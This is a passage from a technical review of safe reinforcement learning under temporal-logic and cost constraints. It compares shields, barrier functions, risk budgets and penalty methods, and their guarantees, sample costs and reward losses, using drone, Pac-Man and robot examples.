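Newer work changes the objective or the source of data. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses an automaton to assign rewards and measures regret by the long-run average reward. This average can be zero even when a recurrence rule is satisfied. For example, a drone that gets a reward of 1 for each return to base, and returns at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeps returning forever but has an average reward of zero. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025)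 claims the first near-optimal sample bounds for recurrence under a constraint. The samples come from a simulator in which the learner can try any action in any state, so violations there do no harm. The paper leaves to future research the case of several constraints at once and the wider class of rules that automata on infinite runs can express. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) does not require knowledge of the MDP's parameters and aims only for optimality in the limit.

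### Keeping a recurrence rule while learning

A designer who knows the transition graph can also protect a recurrence rule during training with a shield. The designer first uses the graph alone to compute the region of product states from which some policy completes rounds forever with probability one. The shield then blocks every action that could lead outside this region. At least one action always remains, because the policy that completes rounds forever never leaves the region.

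Within the region, the learner and the fallback policy take turns controlling the drone. The learner has control for a fixed number of steps, say 500, and then the fallback policy has control until the automaton completes a round. Each of the fallback policy's turns ends in a completed round with probability one, so the automaton completes infinitely many rounds with probability one, whatever the learner does during its turns.

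In the 2021 delivery algorithm, returning control to the learner could break the guarantee, because each turn of the fallback policy could fail. Here, each turn succeeds with probability one, so the probability that all turns succeed is also one, however many there are. However, a round can take arbitrarily long, which a rule with a deadline would not allow.

If the drone starts outside the region, the fallback policy has to fly it there first. The probability that the drone keeps the rule is then at least the probability that it reaches the region. To check whether this lower bound is at least p, a designer needs the transition probabilities, or intervals containing them, as well as the graph.

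For some machines the region is empty, because a rare fault can disable them in any state. No policy can then keep the rule forever with positive probability. The designer can still choose a service life and treat its end as a deadline. A drone with a one-in-a-million chance of falling into the trap on each flight has a 0.99 probability of completing 10,000 flights without falling in.

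## Do the guarantees survive continuous states and neural networks?

A real drone's position, speed and battery charge vary continuously, but the backward recursion needs a separate value for every state. Dividing three position coordinates, three velocity components and the battery charge into 100 levels each gives 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, states, before the automaton and the clock multiply them. In timing tests by Lin and colleagues, the recursion took about 1.5 milliseconds per state, if their times are in seconds. At that speed, 10¹⁴ states would take about 4,700 years.

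A coarser grid has fewer cells but gives weaker bounds. The drone can reach the next cell in one step from one edge of a large cell but not from the other, so the probability interval for this move has to run from almost 0 to almost 1.

Neural networks can handle continuous states because they estimate values for states the drone has never visited. The proof for the risk budget holds for any policy, so the guarantee survives when a network only chooses actions. If a network also supplies the bound, the guarantee can fail, because the bound may be accurate in most states and far too optimistic in a few. A shield that relies on this bound permits dangerous actions in those states, and a learner that finds reward there keeps going back.

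Some methods for continuous spaces replace the table with a formula based on the drone's motion, and their guarantee holds only if the real drone moves as the formula assumes. Others learn a simulator from data, and their guarantee depends on how accurate its predictions are. A learned estimate of the risk can also replace the table, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate's largest error.

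### Comparing the time left with the travel time

Yüksel and colleagues use a motion formula and write the rules in signal temporal logic, which can express rules such as "visit a charger at least once in every 90 steps" for a drone that moves freely in space. The chargers can also move, along paths the drone doesn't know in advance.

Their method uses control barrier functions. Such a function turns the current state into a number that stays at or above zero as long as the agent remains within a permitted set. Here the number is a time margin, the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. For a single target it is

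b = τ − (D + vτ) / (u − w),

where τ is the time left, D the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the drone's top speed and w the strongest possible wind. The target may flee for the whole time left, which adds vτ to the distance, and the wind may blow against the drone all the way.

Suppose a drone with a top speed of 5 metres per second is 60 metres from a charger and has 40 seconds to reach it. The wind never exceeds 1 metre per second, and neither does the charger's speed. Then

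b = 40 − (60 + 40) / (5 − 1) = 40 − 25 = 15.

The drone can hover for 15 seconds and still arrive on time, even if the charger moves away throughout.

For several visits in a row, the calculation adds the flight times between targets. In one example, the drone has 65 seconds to reach the charger and then a fixed depot. The depot is at most 80 metres from the charger's present position, but the charger may move 40 metres before the drone reaches it, so the second leg takes up to 120 / 4 = 30 seconds. With 25 seconds allowed for the first leg, the margin for the depot is 65 − 25 − 30 = 10 seconds. The program acts on the smallest margin, which is 10 seconds here. It also chooses the order of the visits before each episode, and prefers orders with fewer repeated visits because they leave more time for exploration.

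### Correcting each action

At every step, the learner proposes a velocity. A solver then looks for the smallest correction that satisfies

b′ + kb ≥ −s.

Here b′ is the rate at which the margin changes, k is a positive number that the designer chooses, and s is a slack that the solver makes positive only if no velocity within the drone's speed limit satisfies the condition without it. With k = 0.1 and no slack, a margin of 10 seconds may shrink by at most 1 second per second, and a margin of 1 second by at most 0.1 seconds per second. The learner therefore has a lot of freedom early on and less as the deadline approaches.

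Yüksel and colleagues prove that if the margin starts at zero or above, it never falls below −s/k. A negative margin means a late arrival, so the theorem bounds the delay. If the slack never exceeds 0.2 and k is 0.1, the drone is at most 2 seconds late. This guarantee is worst-case rather than probabilistic, but the slack is known only during the flight, so before training the designer doesn't know the longest possible delay.

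The printed proof also has a gap, as this calculation (not from the paper) shows. Suppose the charger stands still 100 metres away and the drone has 25 seconds left. The margin is 25 − 100/4 = 0, so a drone that flies at full speed into a steady headwind of 1 metre per second arrives exactly on time. But the solver's condition includes only the drone's commanded velocity, not the wind. At a margin of zero, it requires a commanded speed of 4 metres per second towards the charger. If the learner chooses to hover, the correction raises the command to exactly that speed, and the headwind reduces the drone's actual speed to 3 metres per second. The margin turns negative, the required speed slowly rises, and the drone arrives about 2.3 seconds late. The slack stays at zero throughout, so the theorem implies that the drone should arrive on time.

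A corrected bound adds the effect of the wind to the slack:

longest delay = (s + w/(u − w)) / k.

In the example this is 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 seconds. The designer can also change the condition to require enough progress against the strongest headwind. When the margin is zero, the condition then requires full speed, and the drone arrives on time.

### Moving chargers in simulation

Yüksel and colleagues tested the method with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that uses neural networks, in 300-step episodes. In one task, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every 90-step window while it learned to monitor a goal region. Over ten training runs, it satisfied the rule in 99.56 percent of cases.

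The other task had stricter deadlines. The agent had to reach one moving target within the first 60 steps and stay there for ten, reach another between steps 150 and 180 and stay for ten, and visit a moving charger every 110 steps. It satisfied this rule in 95.2 percent of cases. The paper attributes the failures mainly to slightly late arrivals when the speed limit made the condition impossible to satisfy. The missing wind term could cause similar delays. A short delay may do no harm if the battery has some reserve, but it still violates a hard deadline.

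The motion model is a single integrator, so the agent can switch instantly to any velocity up to its top speed. A real drone can't do this because it has mass. If it is flying away from the charger at 5 metres per second and can change its velocity by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 5 seconds to turn around and reach full speed in the other direction. By then it is back where it started to brake, so a calculated margin of 3 seconds would be too small. Yüksel and colleagues suggest adding the turning time to the travel time, but leave a full analysis of other kinds of motion to later work.

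### Checking actions in a learned simulator

If the designer has no motion formula, the agent can learn a simulator from its own experience and test each proposed action in it. Goodall and Belardinelli use such learned models in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024). Before the drone acts, the program simulates many possible futures and calculates the share that break the rule. If that share is too high, the fallback policy takes over.

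This estimate can be wrong because the number of simulated flights is limited and because the simulator differs from the real world. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 simulated flights bring the sampling error below 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. More flights reduce it further, but they don't reduce the simulator's error. Suppose that at every step, the simulator's probability for any event is within 0.001 of the true one. Over 62 steps, the chance of satisfying the rule can then be off by up to 62 × 0.001 = 0.062. Together, the two errors can total 0.112. To establish a real chance of 0.9, the simulated chance would have to be 1.012, which is impossible. If the error per step is 0.0005, a simulated chance of 0.981 is enough.

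In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) build a shield that can work with different amounts of information. They first develop it for finite MDPs, where the strength of the guarantee depends on what information the program has.

| What the program knows | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Exact transition probabilities | Safety from the start of training |
| Probabilities estimated from data | Safety with statistical confidence |
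| Only a learned estimate of the risk | Convergence as training continues |

Each step has its own risk limit, and these limits add up to no more than the total the designer allows. The learner may take an action if the risk of taking it and then following the fallback policy is below that step's limit. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action. The learner can regain control any number of times. On average, the fallback policy's actions leave the remaining risk unchanged, and each action the learner chooses raises it by at most that step's limit. The total risk is therefore at most the fallback policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the limits.

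The limits are small. If p = 0.9 and the fallback policy fails with probability 0.04, then 0.06 of the allowed 0.1 failure probability is left for 62 steps, or about 0.001 per step. Confirming one such limit with 95 percent confidence would require about 3,100 simulated flights without a failure, even in a perfect simulator.

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, an algorithm that compresses observations into a short description and predicts how that description changes. They report that the shield reliably reduces violations compared with similar methods built on DreamerV3. They state that the guarantee for this version requires a calibrated model, meaning one whose predicted probabilities match real frequencies. A model that hasn't learned from any flights yet can't be calibrated, so a bound for the first episode needs earlier data.

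*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a different kind of model, a Gaussian process, which predicts the next state together with a margin of error. The margin usually widens where data are scarce, so a shield can be more cautious in unfamiliar places, provided the margins are right.

### ProSh

ProSh, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, works without a simulator. It combines a risk budget with a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. The cost might be 1 for every step in which a robot touches an obstacle.

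The shield changes the probabilities with which the learner picks its actions. Suppose the remaining budget is 5, and the learner wants to take a fast route 60 percent of the time and a slow route 40 percent of the time. The critic estimates their costs at 8 and 3, an average of 6. The safest action has an estimated cost of 2. Ignoring the discount, the shield mixes in this action with probability λ such that

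(1 − λ) × 6 + λ × 2 = 5,

which gives λ = 0.25. The learner now takes the fast route with probability 0.45, the slow route with probability 0.30 and the safest action with probability 0.25. If the estimates are correct, the expected cost is exactly 5.

If the critic's estimates are wrong, the errors can add up. Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ the discount factor for costs. In each step, the estimates for the current action and the next state can both be off by Δ. In a remark, the paper gives the resulting excess over the budget as γΔ/(1 − γ), which is 0.99 for γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01. The theorem proved in the appendix gives about twice as much, 2Δ/(1 − γ), or 2 for the same values.

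The table uses the theorem's formula and costs of at most 1 per step. With either excess, the bound on the probability of breaking a rule would be above 1, so a budget of 0.1 would be useless. The critic is much less accurate early in training.

| Critic's largest error Δ | Excess at γ = 0.99 | Excess at γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
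| Highest possible total cost | 100 | 200 |

The bound is higher than the highest cost any agent could incur until Δ falls below 0.5. The designer can leave room for the error by starting with a smaller budget, but with a cost limit of 10 and γ = 0.995, this works only once Δ is at most 0.025 in every state. The paper gives several conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero during training, but none of them makes it small in the first episode. That would require a critic that is already accurate when training begins.

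Random exploration makes the bound even weaker. If the agent replaces its shielded action with an arbitrary one in 1 percent of steps, the paper's formula for noise adds about 50 to the bound at γ = 0.99. The experiments add a random disturbance to every action, so a formula based on a small share of random steps doesn't describe them well.

The bound also applies to the expected discounted cost, which differs from the probability of breaking a rule. If the drone incurs a cost of 1 for missing its deadline at step 62, discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces that cost to 0.536. A budget of 0.1 then allows a failure probability of up to 0.187, even with a perfect critic.

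### ProSh in six robot tasks

The experimental results were much better than the bound suggests. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained ProSh three times on each of six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Two tasks limit how fast a robot may run or hop. In the others, a robot has to circle without leaving an area, or reach a goal without touching hazards.

| Task | Cost limit | Cost of ProSh during training |
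|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | Below the limit throughout |
| Hopper | 10 | Below the limit throughout |
| Point Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a short initial phase |
| Car Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a short initial phase |
| Point Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not reliably |
| Car Goal | 5 | Average below the limit, but one standard deviation above the average exceeds it |

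Four of the five competing methods exceeded the limit in at least five of the six tasks. The fifth, PPO-Saute, which adjusts the reward according to the remaining safety budget, stayed within it in all six. ProSh kept costs low in practice, but the results show only costs and rewards, not the critic's error, so they don't test the theorem. The initial phases in the two circle tasks fit the theory, which offers little protection while the critic has had little training.

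### Reasoning about noisy sensors

A neural network may assign a probability of 0.8 to an obstacle ahead in a camera image. A shield that accepts only yes or no has to round this number, but the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses it directly. The designer writes a short logic program with statements such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". The program combines these statements with the network's obstacle probabilities to calculate how likely each action is to be safe.

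In this example, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose braking is always safe, and the learner would choose each action half the time. Its chance of a safe move is then 0.64. The shield multiplies each action's probability by its safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

- Accelerate: 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64 = 0.22
- Brake: 0.5 × 1 / 0.64 = 0.78

The chance of a safe move rises to 0.84. The paper proves that this step never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the logic program. The new chance is the average of the squared safety values divided by the average safety value, and this ratio can't be lower than the average safety value.

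However, the theorem doesn't set a minimum probability of safety. If every action is safe with probability 0.5, the shielded policy is too. As with other shields that check single steps, small risks can add up over an episode. By a separate theorem, learning converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect, but this doesn't limit violations during learning.

In tests with a simple star-collecting game, Pac-Man and car racing, the agent committed 51.3 percent fewer violations than ordinary PPO when the sensors were noisy, and 24.5 percent fewer than an agent with a yes-or-no shield. In car racing, the yes-or-no shield caused 18 percent more violations than PPO even without sensor noise, because the sensors didn't capture the car's momentum. Treating a heavy drone as a single integrator makes the same error of leaving out momentum.

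Rules with deadlines require the program to look further ahead, and its size then grows rapidly. Yang, Marra and colleagues measured this in Pac-Man.

| Steps of lookahead | Size of the compiled program | Evaluation time in seconds | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 | Not reported |

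Looking further ahead made the agent safer, but looking even four steps ahead took too long for a moving robot, and the delivery rule needs 62 steps. The method also requires a fixed list of actions, so it can't yet control a continuous steering angle.

### Penalties that respond to violations

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give up the shield altogether. Their method, PPO-LTL, follows each temporal rule with an automaton and charges a cost when the agent breaks it. If the average cost is above a limit, the program increases the weight λ of the penalty:

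λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − limit)).

The formula raises the weight only after the agent has exceeded the limit. With a step size of 0.01, a limit of 0.02 and a measured cost of 0.25, the weight rises by only 0.0023 in one update, and nothing blocks a dangerous action in the meantime.

The paper's theorem states that training converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or to λ no longer bring an improvement. This neighbourhood may be large, because one term in the bound depends on the largest possible gradient and doesn't shrink with longer training. The theorem doesn't bound constraint violations during training.

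In CARLA, a driving simulator, the stricter of two PPO-LTL variants had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for ordinary PPO. Each method had only three runs, and the results varied widely between runs. The stricter variant's reported average cost was 0.25, more than twelve times its limit of 0.02. The more relaxed variant's cost was 0.08, within its limit of 0.1.

In ZonesEnv, where a robot moves between coloured zones, the two PPO-LTL variants hit walls at rates of 4.3 and 4.7 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for PPO. The temporal rules don't cover wall hits, so this doesn't mean PPO-LTL broke those rules more often, but it shows that penalties for breaking some rules don't automatically make the robot safer in other ways.

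### Counting episodes instead of states

Randomly switching between a fallback policy and an unconstrained learner is easier to extend to continuous states than a shield, because it requires knowing only how reliable the fallback policy is over a whole episode. The designer can freeze that policy before training and estimate its reliability from a fixed number of test episodes.

In a continuous space, the program can't keep a separate count for each starting state, because no two flights start in exactly the same one. The starting states for test flights and training episodes therefore have to come from the same distribution, and the guarantee holds on average over those states. From an unusually difficult one, the chance of success may be below p. The fallback policy also has to stay frozen, because a network that keeps training may become less reliable than it was in the tests.

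## What does the guarantee cost in reward and in training time?

A drone that flies a reliable fallback policy in every episode meets the requirement but collects little reward on the way. Let R_free be the highest average reward per episode that any policy can earn without the rule, and R* the highest that a policy can earn while satisfying the rule with probability p. Let R_left be the highest reward still possible after a safety check has removed actions, and R_now what the drone earns at its current stage of training. Then

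R_free − R_now = (R_free − R*) + (R* − R_left) + (R_left − R_now).

Suppose the four rewards are 100, 80, 65 and 50. The rule itself lowers the reward by 20, and only a lower p or a longer deadline can reduce that loss. The safety check lowers it by another 15 because its bounds are too pessimistic about some acceptable actions. Better knowledge of the drone would recover part of this. The remaining 15 are lost because the learner hasn't tried some permitted actions often enough. More training can reduce this loss, unless a shield built from training data keeps blocking the untried actions.

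### The delivery drone with and without the rule

Aksaray and colleagues trained their drone on the 8 × 8 grid for 400,000 episodes with p = 0.7 and a slip bound of 0.1, which is the true slip rate. The drone completed 341,060 deliveries, or 85.3 percent. It missed 58,940, about half of the 120,000 that the requirement allows on average. A drone trained with ordinary Q-learning and rewarded only for deliveries completed 143,312, or 35.8 percent, though it did eventually learn a shortest route.

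In a sample flight after the first episode, the constrained drone took its parcel to delivery point D₁. By the end of training it had switched to D₂, which let it collect more reward. A drone trained without the constraint learned within 15,000 episodes to fly quickly to the cell with a reward of 10.

Aksaray and colleagues don't report the unconstrained drone's reward, but it would be roughly 550 in an episode of 62 steps, because a drone that tries to stay over the best cell is there about nine steps in ten and so earns about 9 per step. With the rule, the drone averaged 193.9 per episode over the last 5,000 episodes. The gap of about 350 includes all three losses.

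Runs with longer deadlines show how the loss depends on the time allowed. They all used p = 0.7 and a cautious slip bound of 0.15.

| Time window for each leg | Steps per episode | States in the time-product MDP | Deliveries completed | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62 | 9,548 | 95% | 155.04 |
| 30 | 92 | 14,168 | 97% | 361.99 |
| 40 | 122 | 18,788 | 97% | 582.39 |

Each extra step adds about 7 units of reward, so a reward of 155 in a 62-step episode corresponds to 22 steps of good monitoring. The delivery and the caution around it take up the other 40 or so steps. That number stays close to 40 in longer episodes, so it falls from two thirds of a 62-step episode to one third of a 122-step episode. The 122-step episodes earn more reward, but the owner receives about half as many deliveries per hour.

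All three success rates are at least 25 percentage points above the required 0.7. (The paper compares them with 0.85 at this point, although it sets p to 0.7 for these runs.) This margin is a sign that the bounds are loose, and Aksaray and colleagues attribute it mainly to the slip bound.

### Caution about slips costs more than a high requirement

They also varied the slip bound and the required probability together, keeping the true slip rate at 0.1. Each cell of the table shows the share of deliveries completed and the average reward over the last 5,000 episodes.

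| Assumed slip bound | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 54.1%, reward 205.8 | 69.0%, reward 195.9 | 83.9%, reward 193.9 |
| 0.15 | 75.8%, reward 175.4 | 90.2%, reward 176.7 | 95.5%, reward 155.5 |
| 0.20 | 93.6%, reward 141.6 | 98.1%, reward 144.1 | 99.0%, reward 130.6 |

With the correct slip bound, raising the required probability p from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the reward by only 6 percent. At p = 0.7, raising the slip bound from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the reward by 33 percent, from 193.9 to 130.6. The drone then completes 99.0 percent of its deliveries, although the designer asked for only 70 percent.

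In two comparisons from the table, lowering p from 0.7 to 0.5 doesn't recover the reward lost to a looser slip bound. The drone completes fewer deliveries and earns less reward with a slip bound of 0.15 and p = 0.5 than with a bound of 0.1 and p = 0.7. The same is true of a bound of 0.2 with p = 0.5 compared with 0.15 and p = 0.7.

The slip-counting formula may explain why. Consider a drone at distance 8 with 14 steps left and another at distance 2 with four steps left. With a slip bound of 0.1, the lower bounds on their chances of success are nearly equal, at 0.956 and 0.948. With a slip bound of 0.2, they fall to 0.698 and 0.819. Raising the slip bound lowers the bound on success more for long routes than for short ones, so no single change to p restores the original choice of actions.

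Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Aksaray and colleagues write that raising p reduces the reward, but in two of the three rows the reward rises slightly between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. They give one figure per setting and no measure of spread. The table also shows 83.9 percent for the settings that produced 85.3 percent in the main run. Over 400,000 independent episodes, chance variation in deliveries would explain a difference of only about 0.1 points, so the 1.4-point gap probably arose because the runs differed in length or in what the drone learned. The fall from 193.9 to 130.6 is far larger than these discrepancies.

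### The best policy among the remaining actions

Aksaray and colleagues note that Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the algorithm updates every table entry infinitely often and lowers the learning rate appropriately. But their algorithm never tries an action it has deleted, so it can at most find the best policy among the remaining actions, with the fallback policy in control wherever none remain. This policy is not guaranteed to solve the stated problem.

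The policy can be too cautious even when the designer knows every probability exactly. Take the line from 8 to 0 again, with ten steps, a slip rate of 0.1 and p = 0.7. Suppose the only reward comes from taking "back" at position 5 with seven steps left. The algorithm deletes this action, so the drone never earns the reward.

A compliant policy could earn it sometimes. The fallback policy succeeds with probability 0.749, which leaves 0.049 of extra risk. The drone reaches position 5 without a slip with probability 0.729. From there, "forward" followed by the fallback policy gives a 0.856 chance of success, and "back" gives 0.531. The drone can therefore go back in a share of these cases equal to

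0.049 / (0.729 × 0.325) = 0.21.

It would earn the reward in about 15 percent of all episodes and still meet p = 0.7. It would have to choose at random to do this, whereas the final policy in the 2021 algorithm always takes the action with the highest table entry.

The learned policy can also be too lenient. In the earlier counterexample, the reward was at position 3, and the best remaining policy succeeded with probability 0.628. Q-learning would converge to that policy because it earns more than any compliant one. R_left is then higher than R*, and the second term in the breakdown of losses is negative.

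A smaller mismatch between the stated problem and the algorithm arises at the end of each episode. The problem adds up rewards over all episodes, and the drone starts each episode where the last one ended. But the algorithm never updates the table entries for the final time step, so it doesn't learn that ending near a valuable cell would help in the next episode.

### A larger table with fewer actions

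The guarantee lengthens training because the time-product MDP gives the learner more states to learn about, but it also shortens training because the safety check leaves fewer actions to try.

For the delivery drone, a table with one row per cell has 64 × 9 = 576 entries. The table for the time-product MDP has 9,548 × 9 = 85,932 entries, about 150 times as many. The safety check would have to remove more than 99 percent of these entries to bring the table back to 576.

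This comparison is fair only if the alternative is a learner that ignores the delivery. A learner that must learn to meet the deadlines needs the larger table anyway, so deleting bad actions only reduces what it has to learn. The switching method avoids the larger table, which explains its higher reward in short training runs.

The computation takes little time. Aksaray and colleagues needed 537 seconds for 400,000 constrained episodes and 200 seconds for the same number of unconstrained ones. Building the time-product MDP and deleting actions took 3.4 seconds for 62-step episodes and 22.7 seconds for 122-step episodes, so the time grew faster than the number of states. Training on a real drone would take much longer, because 400,000 episodes of 62 steps last 287 days at one move per second.

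The training time saved by deleting actions depends on what those actions would have done. Suppose one of nine actions in every state ends the episode at once, and an untrained agent chooses at random. It survives ten steps with probability (8/9)¹⁰, or 0.31, but 62 steps with probability 0.0007. If the only reward comes at the end of the 62 steps, the agent needs about 1,500 episodes on average to reach it once. A shield that removes the fatal action lets the agent get that far in every episode. The saving is smaller in the delivery task, where a bad move delays the drone but doesn't end the episode.

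### What shields saved in Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues report in their abstract that learning with a shield needs orders of magnitude fewer episodes. Fatal actions are common in their experiments. In their Pac-Man game, the agent gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. The episode ends when the agent clears the maze or is caught. They trained an agent for 300 episodes with and without a shield that looked ten steps ahead.

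| Maze size and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one | 10 minutes | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two | 18 minutes | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three | 61 minutes | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four | 5.5 hours | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

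In the smallest maze, these rates correspond to about 252 wins with the shield and 12 without it. That is a large effect, but the claim about orders of magnitude would need a comparison of how many episodes each agent takes to reach a certain score, and the table doesn't give those numbers.

High scores also don't always mean that the agent was safe. In the largest maze, the shielded Pac-Man's win rate rounded to 0 percent, so ghosts caught him in at least 299 of 300 episodes. He still averaged 339.9 points despite losing 500 each time he was caught, so he must have eaten an average of at least 84 dots per episode. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ahead ten steps isn't enough to keep him from being surrounded.

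The warehouse experiment had a similar reward scheme, with forklift trucks in place of ghosts. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit, where all the trucks have to deliver their packages. Without a shield, the agent succeeded in 16 percent of its episodes and scored −186 on average. Shielding two crossings raised these figures to 31 percent and −27.6, and shielding eight raised them to 71 percent and 420. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

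Part of the improvement comes from the shield's own choices rather than faster learning. The Pac-Man learner receives only three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision is imminent and whether a ghost is one step away. It can't plan an escape route from these, while the shield uses a map, a model of the ghosts and up to 269,426 model-checking results. Switching the shield off after training would show how much the agent had learned, but the tables only cover training with the shield on. Shielded episodes probably also contain more moves, because Pac-Man survives longer, so the shielded learner looks faster when training is measured in episodes than it would if measured in moves.

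Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can restrict exploration and lead to a worse final policy, so they temporarily loosened theirs whenever progress stalled. A shield is therefore most likely to shorten training when mistakes end episodes early and the learner doesn't need a larger table. It is more likely to lengthen training when mistakes don't hinder learning and the best route passes through states the shield blocks.

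A constraint can speed up learning in theory as well. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) study a system with unknown linear dynamics, whose state is a single number that must stay within a safe region with high probability. They compare their algorithm with truncated linear controllers, which are non-linear. Whenever the safety limit affects the best controller, this non-linearity makes learning faster than it would be without the limit. Their proof covers this one-dimensional system, not rules with several stages.

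### Why strict compliance takes more data

For constrained MDPs in general, theory shows how much more data a learner needs if its final policy has to respect the limit exactly. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give the learner a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They compare two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may fall short of the best reward by ε and violate the constraint by ε. Under strict feasibility, it may fall short in reward by ε but may not violate the constraint at all. (In this part of the theory, ε is a tolerance and not the slip bound.)

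With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, the numbers of samples are, apart from constants and logarithms,

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²).

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the margin by which the safest policy exceeds the constraint's threshold. The relaxed sample count is the same as for an unconstrained MDP, and the strict count is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². The constraint's value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)ζ is the margin as a share of that maximum. A margin of 10 percent means about 100 times as many samples, and a margin of 1 percent about 10,000 times as many. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

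A choice between two routes shows where ζ² comes from. Suppose p = 0.9. The scenic route earns 80 and succeeds with a probability close to 0.9. The fallback route earns 40 and succeeds with probability 0.9 + ζ. If the scenic route succeeds with probability exactly 0.9, the drone can always take it. If its success probability is lower by Δ, the drone has to use the fallback route in a share of episodes equal to

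Δ / (ζ + Δ).

To lose at most 1 unit of reward, a designer can use the fallback route unnecessarily in at most one episode in 40. So the test flights have to distinguish success rates that differ by about ζ/40. Measuring a rate to within η with 95 percent confidence takes 1.84/η² flights, by Hoeffding's inequality.

| Margin of the fallback route, ζ | Accuracy needed | Test flights |
|---|---|---|
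| 0.08 | 0.002 | 461,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.001 | 1.8 million |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 7.4 million |
| 0.01 | 0.00025 | 29.5 million |

If the designer can accept a success probability of 0.89 instead of 0.9, an accuracy of 0.01 is enough, which takes 18,400 flights regardless of the margin. Strict compliance takes so many flights because a tiny error in the estimated risk can force a large change of route when the fallback policy is only slightly safer.

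The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues tightens the constraint slightly to allow for estimation errors, then solves a series of ordinary MDPs. Each includes a bonus for satisfying the constraint, adjusted according to how well the previous policy complied. The algorithm returns a random mixture of the resulting policies. The designer doesn't have to know ζ, because it can be estimated to within a factor of 2 from further samples.

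*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers long-run average reward, and its upper bound on the samples needed for strict feasibility again grows with 1/(ε²ζ²). *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the distinction between relaxed and strict feasibility to MDPs whose transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. All these results use a simulator and constrain only the final policy, so they don't account for how staying safe while collecting the data affects reward or training time.

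### Lost reward when every episode has to comply

Other work measures this loss as regret, which here means the total reward lost over K training episodes compared with the best compliant policy. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent already has a safe policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a margin m. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses this policy until it has enough data. It then overestimates both the cost of unfamiliar actions, to stay within the limit, and their reward, to keep exploring.

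Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, add optimism about the transition probabilities. Before each episode, their algorithm searches for the policy and the plausible set of probabilities with the highest estimated reward, subject to the pessimistic cost estimate. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tighten the cost estimate in an algorithm called DOPE+. They also point out that the earlier proof requires the penalty for uncertainty never to increase, a condition the original formula can violate. A slightly larger penalty fixes this small flaw.

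The table compares the bounds for episodes of H steps, leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. The first row gives the bounds for Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, which needs no safe policy.

| Algorithm | Bound on lost reward | Policies above the limit during training |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H² S √(AK) | Total excess has the same bound |
| OptPess-LP | H³ √(S³AK) / m | None, with high probability |
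| DOPE | H³ S √(AK) / m | None, with high probability |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S √(AK) / m | None, with high probability |

In every row, the bound grows with √K, so the bound on average loss per episode halves when training lasts four times as long. Requiring zero violation makes the bound larger but doesn't change this rate. For H = 62 and m = 0.2, DOPE's bound is H/m = 310 times OptCMDP's, and DOPE+'s is about 39 times OptCMDP's. These ratios compare guarantees, and the ratios between actual losses may be much smaller.

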